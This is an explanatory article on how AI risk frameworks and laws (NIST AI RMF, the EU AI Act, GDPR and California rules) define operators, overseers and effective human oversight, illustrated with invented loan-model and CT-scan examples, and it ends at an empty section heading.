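# Human roles in AI risk management: what frameworks ask organisations to specify, and whether human oversight is enough

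## Who does what around an AI system, and what is in dispute

An AI risk management framework sets out how an organisation can find, assess, reduce and track the risks of its AI systems. In this field, "risk" means the probability of a harmful event combined with the severity of the harm. Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies can apply a framework when they build or buy a system, and for as long as they run it. The work covers the technology, including its accuracy and security, and also the people involved, including who uses the system, who watches over it, what they need to know, and what they may do when an output looks wrong. Specialists call the division of tasks and decisions between people and an AI system a human-AI configuration, which can range from fully manual to fully autonomous.

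### Voluntary frameworks, certifiable standards and law

Some frameworks are voluntary, such as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists outcomes to aim for, and each organisation decides how much risk it is ready to bear. According to a notice on the web edition, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the framework is being revised.

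A certifiable standard is also voluntary, but an outsider can check whether an organisation meets it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, processes and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. ISO, the international standards body, intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products. Certification bodies audit organisations against those requirements, and a separate standard of July 2025, listed in iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), sets requirements for the certification bodies. Certification covers how an organisation manages AI, and does not establish that a particular model is accurate or that a particular employee catches the model's mistakes.

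The European Union's AI Act is mandatory for everyone within its scope. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, this duty does not start until December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for the other.

### A bank, its supplier and its loan officer

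A software company might build an AI model that helps decide on personal loans and sell it to banks. Under the Act's definitions, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and places it on the market under its own name. A bank that uses the system under its own authority is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

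In everyday usage, an AI system's operator is the person at the controls, such as the loan officer who reads the model's recommendation and handles the application. The Act instead uses "operator" as a collective term for businesses and bodies along the supply chain, including providers and deployers. A bank's lawyer and its branch manager may therefore mean different things by the word.

An overseer is a person whose assignment is to watch the system, or the way others use it, and to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper on the work design of oversight|

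Two groups typically fill the role: domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, and oversight experts, who are trained in how AI systems fail. At the bank, these might be a senior underwriter and a member of the model-risk team.

One person can be both operator and overseer, as when a loan officer doubts an AI system's recommendation and reverses it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, regard this as a design problem because someone whose action the process depends on is part of what they are supposed to oversee. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the system to show when the operator's judgement differs from an outside benchmark.

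### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Baum and Laux replace the metaphor with a causal test of whether a decision would still be made if the person were removed. If not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the process would carry on by default but the person could stop or change it, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop.

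A loan officer is in the loop if no money leaves the bank before the officer clicks "approve", even if the officer clicks without reading. A supervisor is on the loop if the model grants small loans automatically and the supervisor can hold a payment from a dashboard. The two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does not respond, though the difference can look small. On an older scale of automation levels by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, one level has the computer act only if a person approves, and the next has it act unless a person vetoes within a limited time. If the officer is away from the desk, the loan waits under the first and goes out under the second.

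A supervisor's influence also depends on timing, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of oversight. In the synchronous mode, a supervisor can stop a payment before it leaves and so change that customer's outcome. In the asynchronous mode, a supervisor who reads last month's approvals can change only later outcomes, for instance by having the model retrained. In the anticipatory mode, the bank sets limits before the system runs, such as a ceiling on automatic loans, and revises them as it learns how the system behaves. AI agents carry out a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or sending messages, and they may act too fast and too often for anyone to follow. Baum and Laux think the anticipatory mode may stay workable for these agents.

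"Human in the loop" in a bank's risk file also means little unless the bank specifies which decision it refers to. The loan officer may have to sign every loan while the model computes every credit score without human help, and the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

Writers disagree about which arrangement protects people better. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) assign a human in the loop to high and medium risk, and a human on the loop to low risk. They add a "human in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system and its objectives. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial. By the causal test, that researcher is a human in the loop if nothing happens without the approval. Assigning a human in the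 loop to the higher risks assumes that compulsory approval protects people more than a power to intervene. For Baum and Laux, that depends on the people in those roles. An approver who rubber-stamps decisions is in the loop but oversees nothing, so a well-prepared supervisor who never touches most decisions may protect people better.

### What counts as oversight

A person can therefore have the right position in the process and still not oversee anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that covers what else is needed. Its twenty authors, including Baum and Laux, come from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation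 and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The paper considers oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

Because oversight has to be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count as an overseer. The organisation has to appoint overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Oversight is often split across several people, levels or organisations, and each needs an explicit share of the task. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example on paper and, by writing down the roles, found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally appointed overseers.

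Monitoring requires the overseer to receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. At the bank, the screen might omit the age of an income figure, show it on a tab that nobody opens, or show it plainly to an officer who does not realise that old figures mislead the model. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible given the time, the cost and the organisation's rules. An officer with four minutes per file and a target for closed cases may have the formal right to overrule the model but little time or incentive to use it.

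Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they cause harm. The loan officer reverses a wrong refusal.
- **Systemic oversight** works mostly on aggregate data, over days or weeks, and changes the model, the task or the organisation. An analyst sees refusals creeping up among self-employed applicants and has the model retrained.
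- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer can demand the retraining if nobody else does.

The layers depend on each other because unequal treatment of a group may not be visible in any single file, and an officer who suspects a pattern can usually only report it.

The same paper distinguishes aims that demand progressively more of people. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, as when the model goes offline and the officer decides by hand. Error detection requires the officer to notice when a system that seems to be working gives an inadequate output, and to decide whether to override it. The most demanding aim, which the paper calls synergy, is to rely on the system where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong, well enough that the pair outperforms either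 alone. A bank that has rehearsed an outage has tested handover, but not whether its officers would notice a mistaken refusal that looks plausible.

### Measuring a human check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make one doubt it. For example, an officer might follow a model's income estimate even after seeing payslips that contradict it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace the phenomenon to fields such as aviation, before modern AI, and note that technical, psychological, social and normative factors can all contribute. They also mention the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, so a check can go wrong through too much distrust as well as too little.

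Four further terms describe how well a check works. The override rate is the share of AI outputs that a person rejects or changes. The error-detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person catches and corrects. A false override occurs when the person replaces a correct output with a wrong one. Complementarity, the result sought under the synergy aim, occurs when the person and AI together do better than either alone.

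An invented example shows why one number is not enough. Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse, 100 of them wrong, and two officers each review all 1,000.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 50 | 20 |
| False overrides | 30 | 60 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Error-detection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 80 | 140 |

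Both officers overrule the model equally often. Officer A reduces the errors from 100 to 80, and officer B raises them to 140. Even officer A's result counts as complementarity only if A would have made more than 80 errors without the model.

The bank can calculate the override rate from its own logs, and NIST suggests that data on how often and why people overrule deployed systems may be worth collecting. For the other figures, the bank needs to know which outputs were wrong. It may never find out whether it was wrong to refuse an applicant, because that applicant has no loan to repay or default on. Laux and Ruschemeier say more generally that the correct outcome of many oversight decisions will be difficult, perhaps impossible, to identify.

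### The dispute

Kandikatla and Radeljić report general agreement that human oversight is important, and NIST gives only a modest example of a system that may not need it, a model that improves video compression. The dispute is over how much oversight reduces risk. Suppose the bank records that its model sometimes refuses creditworthy applicants, that further testing has not fixed this, and that a loan officer reviews every refusal. Risk managers call the risk left after such measures residual risk. On paper, the review has reduced it, and the bank puts the model into use. People disagree about whether the officer's review is enough to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

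Those who would allow the step can point to the limits of technical safeguards. Article 14 of the AI Act aims human oversight in particular at risks that remain after providers have met the other requirements for high-risk systems, and Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Supporters can also cite Kandikatla and Radeljić, who argue that decisions in fields like healthcare and criminal justice involve accountability and human dignity, which algorithms may not fully capture. On that view, an applicant is owed a person who can listen and answer for the decision, regardless of how well that person detects errors.

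Ben Green makes the best-known objection to human oversight in these sources. In a 2022 article quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, he writes that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions", and that policies requiring human oversight therefore legitimise faulty government algorithms without fixing them. Green would shift the main burden from individual overseers to institutions. The European Parliament was more guarded. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier reproduce, it said that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in every case, and that high-risk systems also need safety by design and properly trained overseers. Gaube and colleagues support oversight but warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control and leave people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent.

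What an organisation has to show depends on whether it may assume that review by its staff works. If the officer's review counts as a control by default, the bank has to show that the officer exists, has been trained and may overrule the model. If the review counts only on evidence, the bank has to show how many wrong refusals its officers catch and how many sound decisions they wrongly overturn. A bank that cannot show this needs some other control, or should not use the model for this purpose. NIST left the question open in 2023, listing the degree to which people have the power and incentive to challenge an AI system's output as a subject for further study.

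## What the NIST framework asks organisations to write down

Appendix C of the NIST framework describes a range of arrangements between people and AI systems, from manual to autonomous. In between, a system may defer to a human expert, or a human decision-maker may treat its output as one more opinion. Unlike Kandikatla and Radeljić, NIST does not match these arrangements to levels of risk, so an organisation has to work out for itself whether its system needs human oversight and where on the range it belongs.

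The appendix lists four issues that NIST thinks need more research. One is that organisations have to define and distinguish the roles of people who make decisions and people who oversee the system. Another is bias, because developers put their assumptions into a model, users bring expectations to its output, and an opaque system can make the effect of both worse. NIST includes organisational biases because they can influence who sits on a team and who controls a decision.

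The results of human-AI interaction also vary. In tasks that depend on perception, the AI system can amplify human biases, leading to more biased decisions than the person or the system would make alone. Organisations that allow for this when they set up teams may get complementarity instead, but the appendix gives no way to predict which result a team will get. People differ in how they interpret the same output or explanation, so a screen that informs some users may mislead others.

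NIST ends the appendix with its suggestion about collecting data on overrides, but no provision elsewhere in the framework makes this a task. The introduction to the part on measurement mentions metrics for human-AI configurations without naming any. MANAGE 4.1, a provision on monitoring, includes a mechanism for "appeal and override", but an organisation can set up this mechanism without recording how often people use it.

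### Outcomes and suggestions

The working part of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions. GOVERN covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. For a particular system, MAP covers its context and limits, MEASURE covers its testing, and MANAGE covers the response to its risks. Each function is divided into short numbered provisions that describe an outcome, such as roles that "are documented and are clear". NIST lets organisations decide how to achieve these outcomes and which provisions to apply.

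NIST publishes a companion Playbook, which gives each provision an explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and a reading list. Organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, and NIST describes the Playbook as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full. Eight provisions contain most of what NIST asks for on human roles.

### Responsibilities and training

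Under GOVERN 2.1, an organisation documents roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk. NIST's Playbook chapter, *Govern*, lists positions to cover, from the board and senior management to procurement, testing and oversight. NIST also suggests managing development and testing separately, so that independent testers can correct a system's course. It suggests that organisations also record who is ultimately responsible for the AI's decisions, and whether that person knows the system's intended uses and limitations.

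GOVERN 2.2 covers training for partners as well as staff. NIST suggests that people formally acknowledge their roles, that the organisation tell them about substantial changes to a system, and that they know where to take a concern. The training should suit the job. NIST gives developers and operators as examples of people with technical tasks, and legal, compliance and audit staff as examples of people in oversight roles.

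By those examples, an overseer may never see an individual output. Appendix A of the framework also assigns "governance and oversight" to management, senior leadership and the board. Oversight in this sense is closer to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic and compliance oversight than to a person stopping a wrong decision in real time. An organisation that uses "oversight" in NIST's sense still has to write down whether the person who sees individual outputs is supposed to catch errors.

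Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. The Playbook suggests that they declare how much risk they will tolerate and give each appropriate level of the organisation the power, resources and authorisation to manage it. Overseers depend on this delegation because they can't grant themselves the authority to stop a system or the time to review it.

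GOVERN 3.2 is the most specific of the four. It requires policies and procedures that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for human-AI configurations and for oversight. NIST suggests that organisations distinguish overseers from the people who use or interact with the system, and develop proficiency standards and training protocols for both groups. It does not supply the proficiency standards, which would set out what a person must be able to do before taking on the role. NIST also suggests tracking risk information about each configuration and its outcomes, and having a policy for known difficulties in human-AI teaming and user interface design.

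The Playbook is inconsistent about what a configuration is. In one suggestion under GOVERN 3.2, NIST defines configurations as arrangements that explicitly treat AI systems as members of mainly human teams. That is much narrower than the range in Appendix C and would exclude an ordinary scoring tool that nobody considers a team member. An organisation is safer using the wider meaning, because people can over-rely on that kind of tool too.

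### Limits, proficiency and tests of oversight

MAP 2.2 calls for organisations to document the limits of a system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help those people decide and act. NIST's Playbook chapter *Map* suggests listing the settings outside the system's intended use and checking whether users understand its output correctly. It also suggests testing human-AI configurations "under close to real-world conditions" and recording the results. These tests have to include people, because a model's accuracy on stored data does not show whether a tired doctor will notice its mistakes.

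Under MAP 3.4, an organisation defines, assesses and documents how operators and practitioners become proficient with the system's performance and trustworthiness, and with relevant technical standards and certifications. NIST gives the example of physicians, who bring expertise in medicine and will probably not need to know data science. NIST sees the challenge as making use of that expertise without replacing it, rather than "educating the end user about AI system capabilities".

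The suggested actions for the same provision, by contrast, include training materials on known limitations, certification procedures for operating the system, and information about what exceeds its operational boundaries. They also include identifying features that may trigger known problems such as selective adherence, in which people follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. These actions seem sounder than the general remark about physicians, because a doctor can know a great deal about brain injuries without knowing which ones a particular tool tends to miss.

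MAP 3.5 is the provision most directly concerned with whether human oversight works. It calls for organisations to define, assess and document their oversight processes in line with their GOVERN policies. NIST goes further in the Playbook, calling it "of vital importance" to evaluate the effectiveness of oversight procedures before deployment, at least for critical systems, high-stakes settings and systems deemed high-risk. It also suggests evaluating oversight practices for validity and reliability, and retesting them after extensive changes.

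The Playbook supports the view that organisations should have evidence that a human check works before relying on it. MAP 3.5 itself does not require that evidence, since "assessed" could mean that a lawyer has read the procedure. Because the Playbook is optional, a hospital can report in good faith that it has followed MAP 3.5 without having measured what its overseers catch.

NIST clearly knew the case against human oversight. Its reading lists for these provisions include Ben Green's article on the flaws of oversight policies, Madeleine Clare Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones" and "Humans in the Loop" by Rebecca Crootof and two co-authors, all critical of relying on a person in the process. Green's article is listed under GOVERN 3.2, MAP 2.2 and MAP 3.5. Listing a work does not mean endorsing it, and NIST still treats human oversight in these provisions as something an organisation can make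 work.

### Switching the system off

Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation should have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. It should also assign responsibility for using these mechanisms and make sure the people concerned understand that responsibility. Superseding a system here means bypassing it so that work continues by another route.

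In its Playbook advice on this provision, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, NIST first cautions that performance outside the intended use does not always increase risk. Reasons to bypass or deactivate a system include risks that exceed the organisation's tolerance and problems the organisation cannot fix in time. NIST suggests having backup systems and setting thresholds in advance, then checking those thresholds as part of monitoring. Setting them in advance matters because someone who has to argue for a shutdown from scratch during an incident may well hesitate.

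### Generative AI

NIST released a Generative AI Profile in July 2024, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The Profile applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists "Human-AI Configuration" as one of twelve risks, whereas in the 2023 framework a configuration is an arrangement that may work well or badly. The risk covers arrangements and interactions that lead people to treat a system as if it were human, avoid it without good reason, defer to it too much or become emotionally entangled with it.

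The Profile describes how people can trust AI systems too little or too much. Experts may reject a useful system and deprive themselves or others of its benefits. People may also over-rely on a system as it becomes more reliable, or assume that its content is better than content from other sources. NIST warns that this automation bias can worsen other risks, including confabulation, its term for false content presented with confidence.

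Several of the Profile's suggestions add to the eight provisions. Under MAP 3.4, NIST recommends testing human proficiency separately from the system's capabilities. If the two are tested together, good system performance can mask a reviewer's poor performance. NIST also recommends tests that cover crises and ethically sensitive situations. Under MANAGE 2.4, it recommends specific criteria for deactivation, regular reviews of those criteria, and a plan for telling people why a system was deactivated and what to use instead.

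### A role specification for a head CT tool

An invented example shows what following the eight provisions might produce. A hospital buys a tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The tool flags suspicious scans and moves them to the top of the radiologists' worklist. A radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not, and signs the report.

The hospital might describe this as a human in the loop, which is right for the diagnosis, but the tool alone decides the order of the worklist. If it misses a bleed, that scan waits behind every scan it has flagged, including the false alarms, and no radiologist can correct the mistake before opening the scan. The specification therefore has to describe two configurations for the product, one for diagnosis and one for ordering the worklist.

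| Provision | Entry in the hospital's specification |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | The duty radiologist reads every scan and signs the report. The lead neuroradiologist oversees the tool and reviews its known misses weekly. Radiographers report scans that fail to reach the tool. The IT desk handles outages. |
| GOVERN 2.2 | Radiologists complete training on the tool's typical errors before their first shift with it. The lead neuroradiologist also learns to interpret the monitoring data. All of them confirm that they have read the notice when the supplier changes the model. |
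| GOVERN 2.3 | The chief medical officer accepts the remaining risk in writing and gives the lead neuroradiologist four hours a week for oversight. |
| GOVERN 3.2 | In diagnosis, the tool offers an additional opinion and the radiologist decides. In ordering the worklist, the tool acts by itself and the duty radiologist can move any scan up. A colleague reviews cases that the lead neuroradiologist read. |
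| MAP 2.2 | The tool is for adult scans without contrast dye. It does not look for tumours, fractures or strokes without bleeding. It may miss small bleeds. A scan without a flag is not a normal scan. |
| MAP 3.4 | Each radiologist reads a set of 60 scans, including some that the tool got wrong, before using it and once a year afterwards. Pass mark: *blank*. |
| MAP 3.5 | Before launch, radiologists read 400 archived scans with the tool, at their usual pace and with the usual interruptions. The hospital counts the misses they catch and the correct flags they dismiss. It repeats the test after a major update. Minimum result: *blank*. |
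| MANAGE 2.4 | The duty radiologist may turn off the reordering for a shift. The lead neuroradiologist may suspend the tool. The worklist then returns to clinical urgency and time of arrival. Number of misses that triggers a suspension: *blank*. |

The hospital, not NIST, chose the 60 scans, the four hours and the weekly review, and another hospital could write much smaller numbers under the same provisions. The blanks are harder to fill in than these entries.

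### The blanks

The table does not include time per case, because no provision calls for it. The closest is a suggestion in the NIST Playbook to match oversight resources to the level of risk. If the department schedules twelve head scans an hour, each gets five minutes, including dictating the report. The hospital could train its radiologists well and then raise the schedule to twenty an hour without changing its specification. But the launch test would no longer match working conditions, so a careful hospital would record the pace of the test and treat a faster schedule as a reason to repeat it.

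To set the minimum test result, the hospital needs to decide what share of the tool's errors its radiologists must catch. Where no law or professional guideline sets a limit, NIST expects the organisation to define a reasonable one. A hospital can therefore satisfy these provisions even if its radiologists catch half of the tool's errors, provided its leaders have accepted that result.

Even a hospital that has chosen a number may struggle to test it. Suppose that 60 of the 400 archived scans show a bleed, that the tool misses 6 of the 60, and that the radiologists catch 4 of those 6. The error-detection rate for missed bleeds is 67%, but with so few misses the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 96%. To estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points, the hospital would need roughly 85 misses, which would take about 5,700 scans at the same rates.

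It could instead select scans that the tool is known to get wrong. Radiologists would then have far fewer scans to read, but they may look harder than on an ordinary night if they meet an error every few minutes. NIST's suggestions to use realistic conditions and to evaluate oversight reliably are therefore in some tension, and NIST does not say how to balance them.

The 67% also means little without a comparison. If the same radiologists would have found 5 of the 6 bleeds without the tool, the lack of an alert may have led them to overlook one. NIST notes that managing the risks of systems that augment or replace human work requires some human baseline, and that baselines are hard to standardise because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. To get a baseline here, the hospital would have other radiologists read the scans without the tool, which would roughly double the cost of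 the test. The hospital has a reason to pay for this, because reading a scan is a perceptual task and NIST warns in Appendix C that AI systems can amplify human biases in such tasks.

The provision on who may switch the tool off is satisfied once someone has the responsibility and understands it, so the hospital could give it to a committee that meets once a month. A radiologist who saw the tool miss two bleeds in one night could then only send an email. The table therefore gives the duty radiologist limited power to switch the tool off, and reserves full suspension for the lead neuroradiologist, who can see whether the misses form a pattern.

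Formal permission to shut down a system may not be enough if colleagues resent the slower worklist that follows. In the Playbook's advice on risk culture, NIST recommends "effective challenge", in which experts question important decisions and have the authority and stature to change them. NIST applies this to the design and implementation of systems. Extending it to a night shift seems reasonable, but the hospital would have to do that itself.

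### A framework under revision

The wording of these provisions may soon change. According to the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*, the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST will update the Playbook after it revises the framework. It does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026.

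The revision could affect GOVERN 3.2 because its parent category, GOVERN 3, begins with the words "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". The category contains only two provisions. GOVERN 3.1 calls for diverse teams. GOVERN 3.2, on human roles and oversight, does not mention diversity, so NIST could move it to the accountability provisions under GOVERN 2 without rewording it. If NIST deleted the whole category instead, the framework would lose its clearest requirement to distinguish the roles of operators and overseers. The Playbook's advice on MAP 3.4 also relies on the proficiency standards that organisations set under GOVERN 3.2. The instruction, as NIST reports it, does not target human oversight, and relocation seems more likely than deletion. It would still be sensible for a hospital to write the substance of the provision into its own policy rather than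 only cite its number.

NIST's vocabulary has also begun to change. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still uses the name "AI Risk Management Framework".

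NIST has been slow to publish guidance that might help the hospital fill in its blanks. It promised guidance on human-AI teaming in the roadmap that accompanies the framework, but the releases on its overview page in mid-2026 did not include any. They did include an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. In August, NIST opened a draft on testing and evaluation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), to public comment until October.

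The division of responsibilities between organisations is also unsettled. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and the agency published its findings in November. NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. For the hospital, this matters when the supplier's update causes the misses. The hospital has specified who may suspend the tool, but it would have to settle in the contract whether the supplier must report the fault to other hospitals.

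## What laws, standards and regulators add

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of what the hospital would otherwise have to negotiate with its supplier. Article 14 sets out what the provider must enable people to do with a high-risk system, and Article 26 sets out whom the deployer must put in charge of it.

### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to the current wording on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Providers may build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

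The provider must also deliver the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar

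The bank's supplier could do much of this with documents and screens. It could warn that the model is unreliable for applicants with irregular income, show which figures led to a refusal and add a button that reverses it. Automation bias is harder to deal with, because an officer who knows about it can still follow a wrong income estimate when tired. Article 14 requires the supplier to support awareness of the bias but does not separately require officers to resist it. Only the general requirement for "effective" oversight covers that, and the article does not define "effective".

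Much therefore depends on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the reverse button exists, but finding out whether officers press it at the right time would take an experiment.

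Providers would normally look to a harmonised standard for the answer. The law presumes that a system complies if it conforms to standards published in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for these standards in 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development at that point.

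One of those is a draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. According to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it contains requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. BSI, the British standards body, released the draft on 30 July 2026 (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, but following a national guide does not bring the presumption of compliance.

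### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The benefit depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches, compared with 20% if the second checker trusts the first. The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer.

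The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so this exception may remove the second check where a mistake harms a person most.

### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The 2026 amendments did not change that sentence (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

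Deployers must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the others in the supply chain and the authorities. A hospital whose CT tool began to miss bleeds after an update would therefore have to report the problem, whatever its contract with the supplier said.

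Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Organisations must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. This could matter for oversight, because an applicant who knows that a model was involved has a better chance of challenging the result.

Deployers are otherwise largely free to organise their own resources. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but Article 26 sets no minimum. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Those logs may contain only the model's recommendations, and the bank can't calculate an override rate unless it also keeps the officer's decisions. Banks meet their monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

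### When the duties start

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The law's recitals attribute the heavier than expected burden on companies to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

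The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new timetable means that an Annex III system that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A private bank could buy a loan model in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without Article 14 or Article 26 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

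The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy among staff who work with AI, but now they have to take measures to support its development. Legislators reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The separate requirement of competence and training for high-risk systems in Article 26 remains.

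### A reviewer does not make a system low-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on whether a system's intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III, and human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A bank is therefore unlikely to avoid these duties by arguing that a loan officer makes the final decision. The classification is the same whether the officer can change the outcome or only signs it.

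At the next step, a provider may exempt a listed system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The type and degree of human involvement may help to show that the system does no more than this, but the provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring human involvement.

The European Commission gives examples of which systems qualify for the exemption. Software that sorts school applications by grade level can qualify, but software that labels documents as more or less useful to the person deciding probably can't, because the label is already a judgement. A system that produces a specific recommendation on a case plays "a decisive role" and is not preparatory, even if a person decides afterwards. The bank's model would be excluded for that reason, and also because it evaluates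 applicants' personal circumstances. Systems that profile people can never use the exemption.

For systems that compare past human decisions, the draft describes "proper" human review as considering the system's result together with what the original decision-maker took into account. The system must also flag any discrepancy and provide information about it. This description is useful, but it covers only comparisons made after a person has finished an assessment. BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?*, which discusses the draft from an employer's point of view, adds that the Commission considers how people make decisions in practice, especially where they systematically rely on AI output.

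The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would be the natural place to explain effective oversight. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) describes the draft as the reference text for classification decisions taken before December 2027.

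### Where the quality of review does matter

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

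Under the GDPR, a decision with enough human involvement is no longer "solely" automated, which gives a reason to ask whether the person's involvement is real. The European data protection authorities' guidelines on the article require that involvement to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. After the *SCHUFA* ruling, a bank also can't assume that an officer's signature is enough human involvement if the decision draws strongly on an automated score.

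California goes further and defines human involvement in the rules themselves. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the requirements for that use. Human involvement means that a reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If all three conditions are met, the technology does not "substantially replace" human decision-making and those requirements do not apply.

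The second condition matters most for rubber-stamping. A loan officer who clicks "approve" without reading is in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, but does not count as human involvement under California's definition. The definition also gives businesses an incentive to overstate how well their reviewers meet it, since a business with qualifying reviewers has fewer obligations towards consumers. It does not require businesses to show that their reviewers catch mistakes.

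### Agencies, AI agents and management systems

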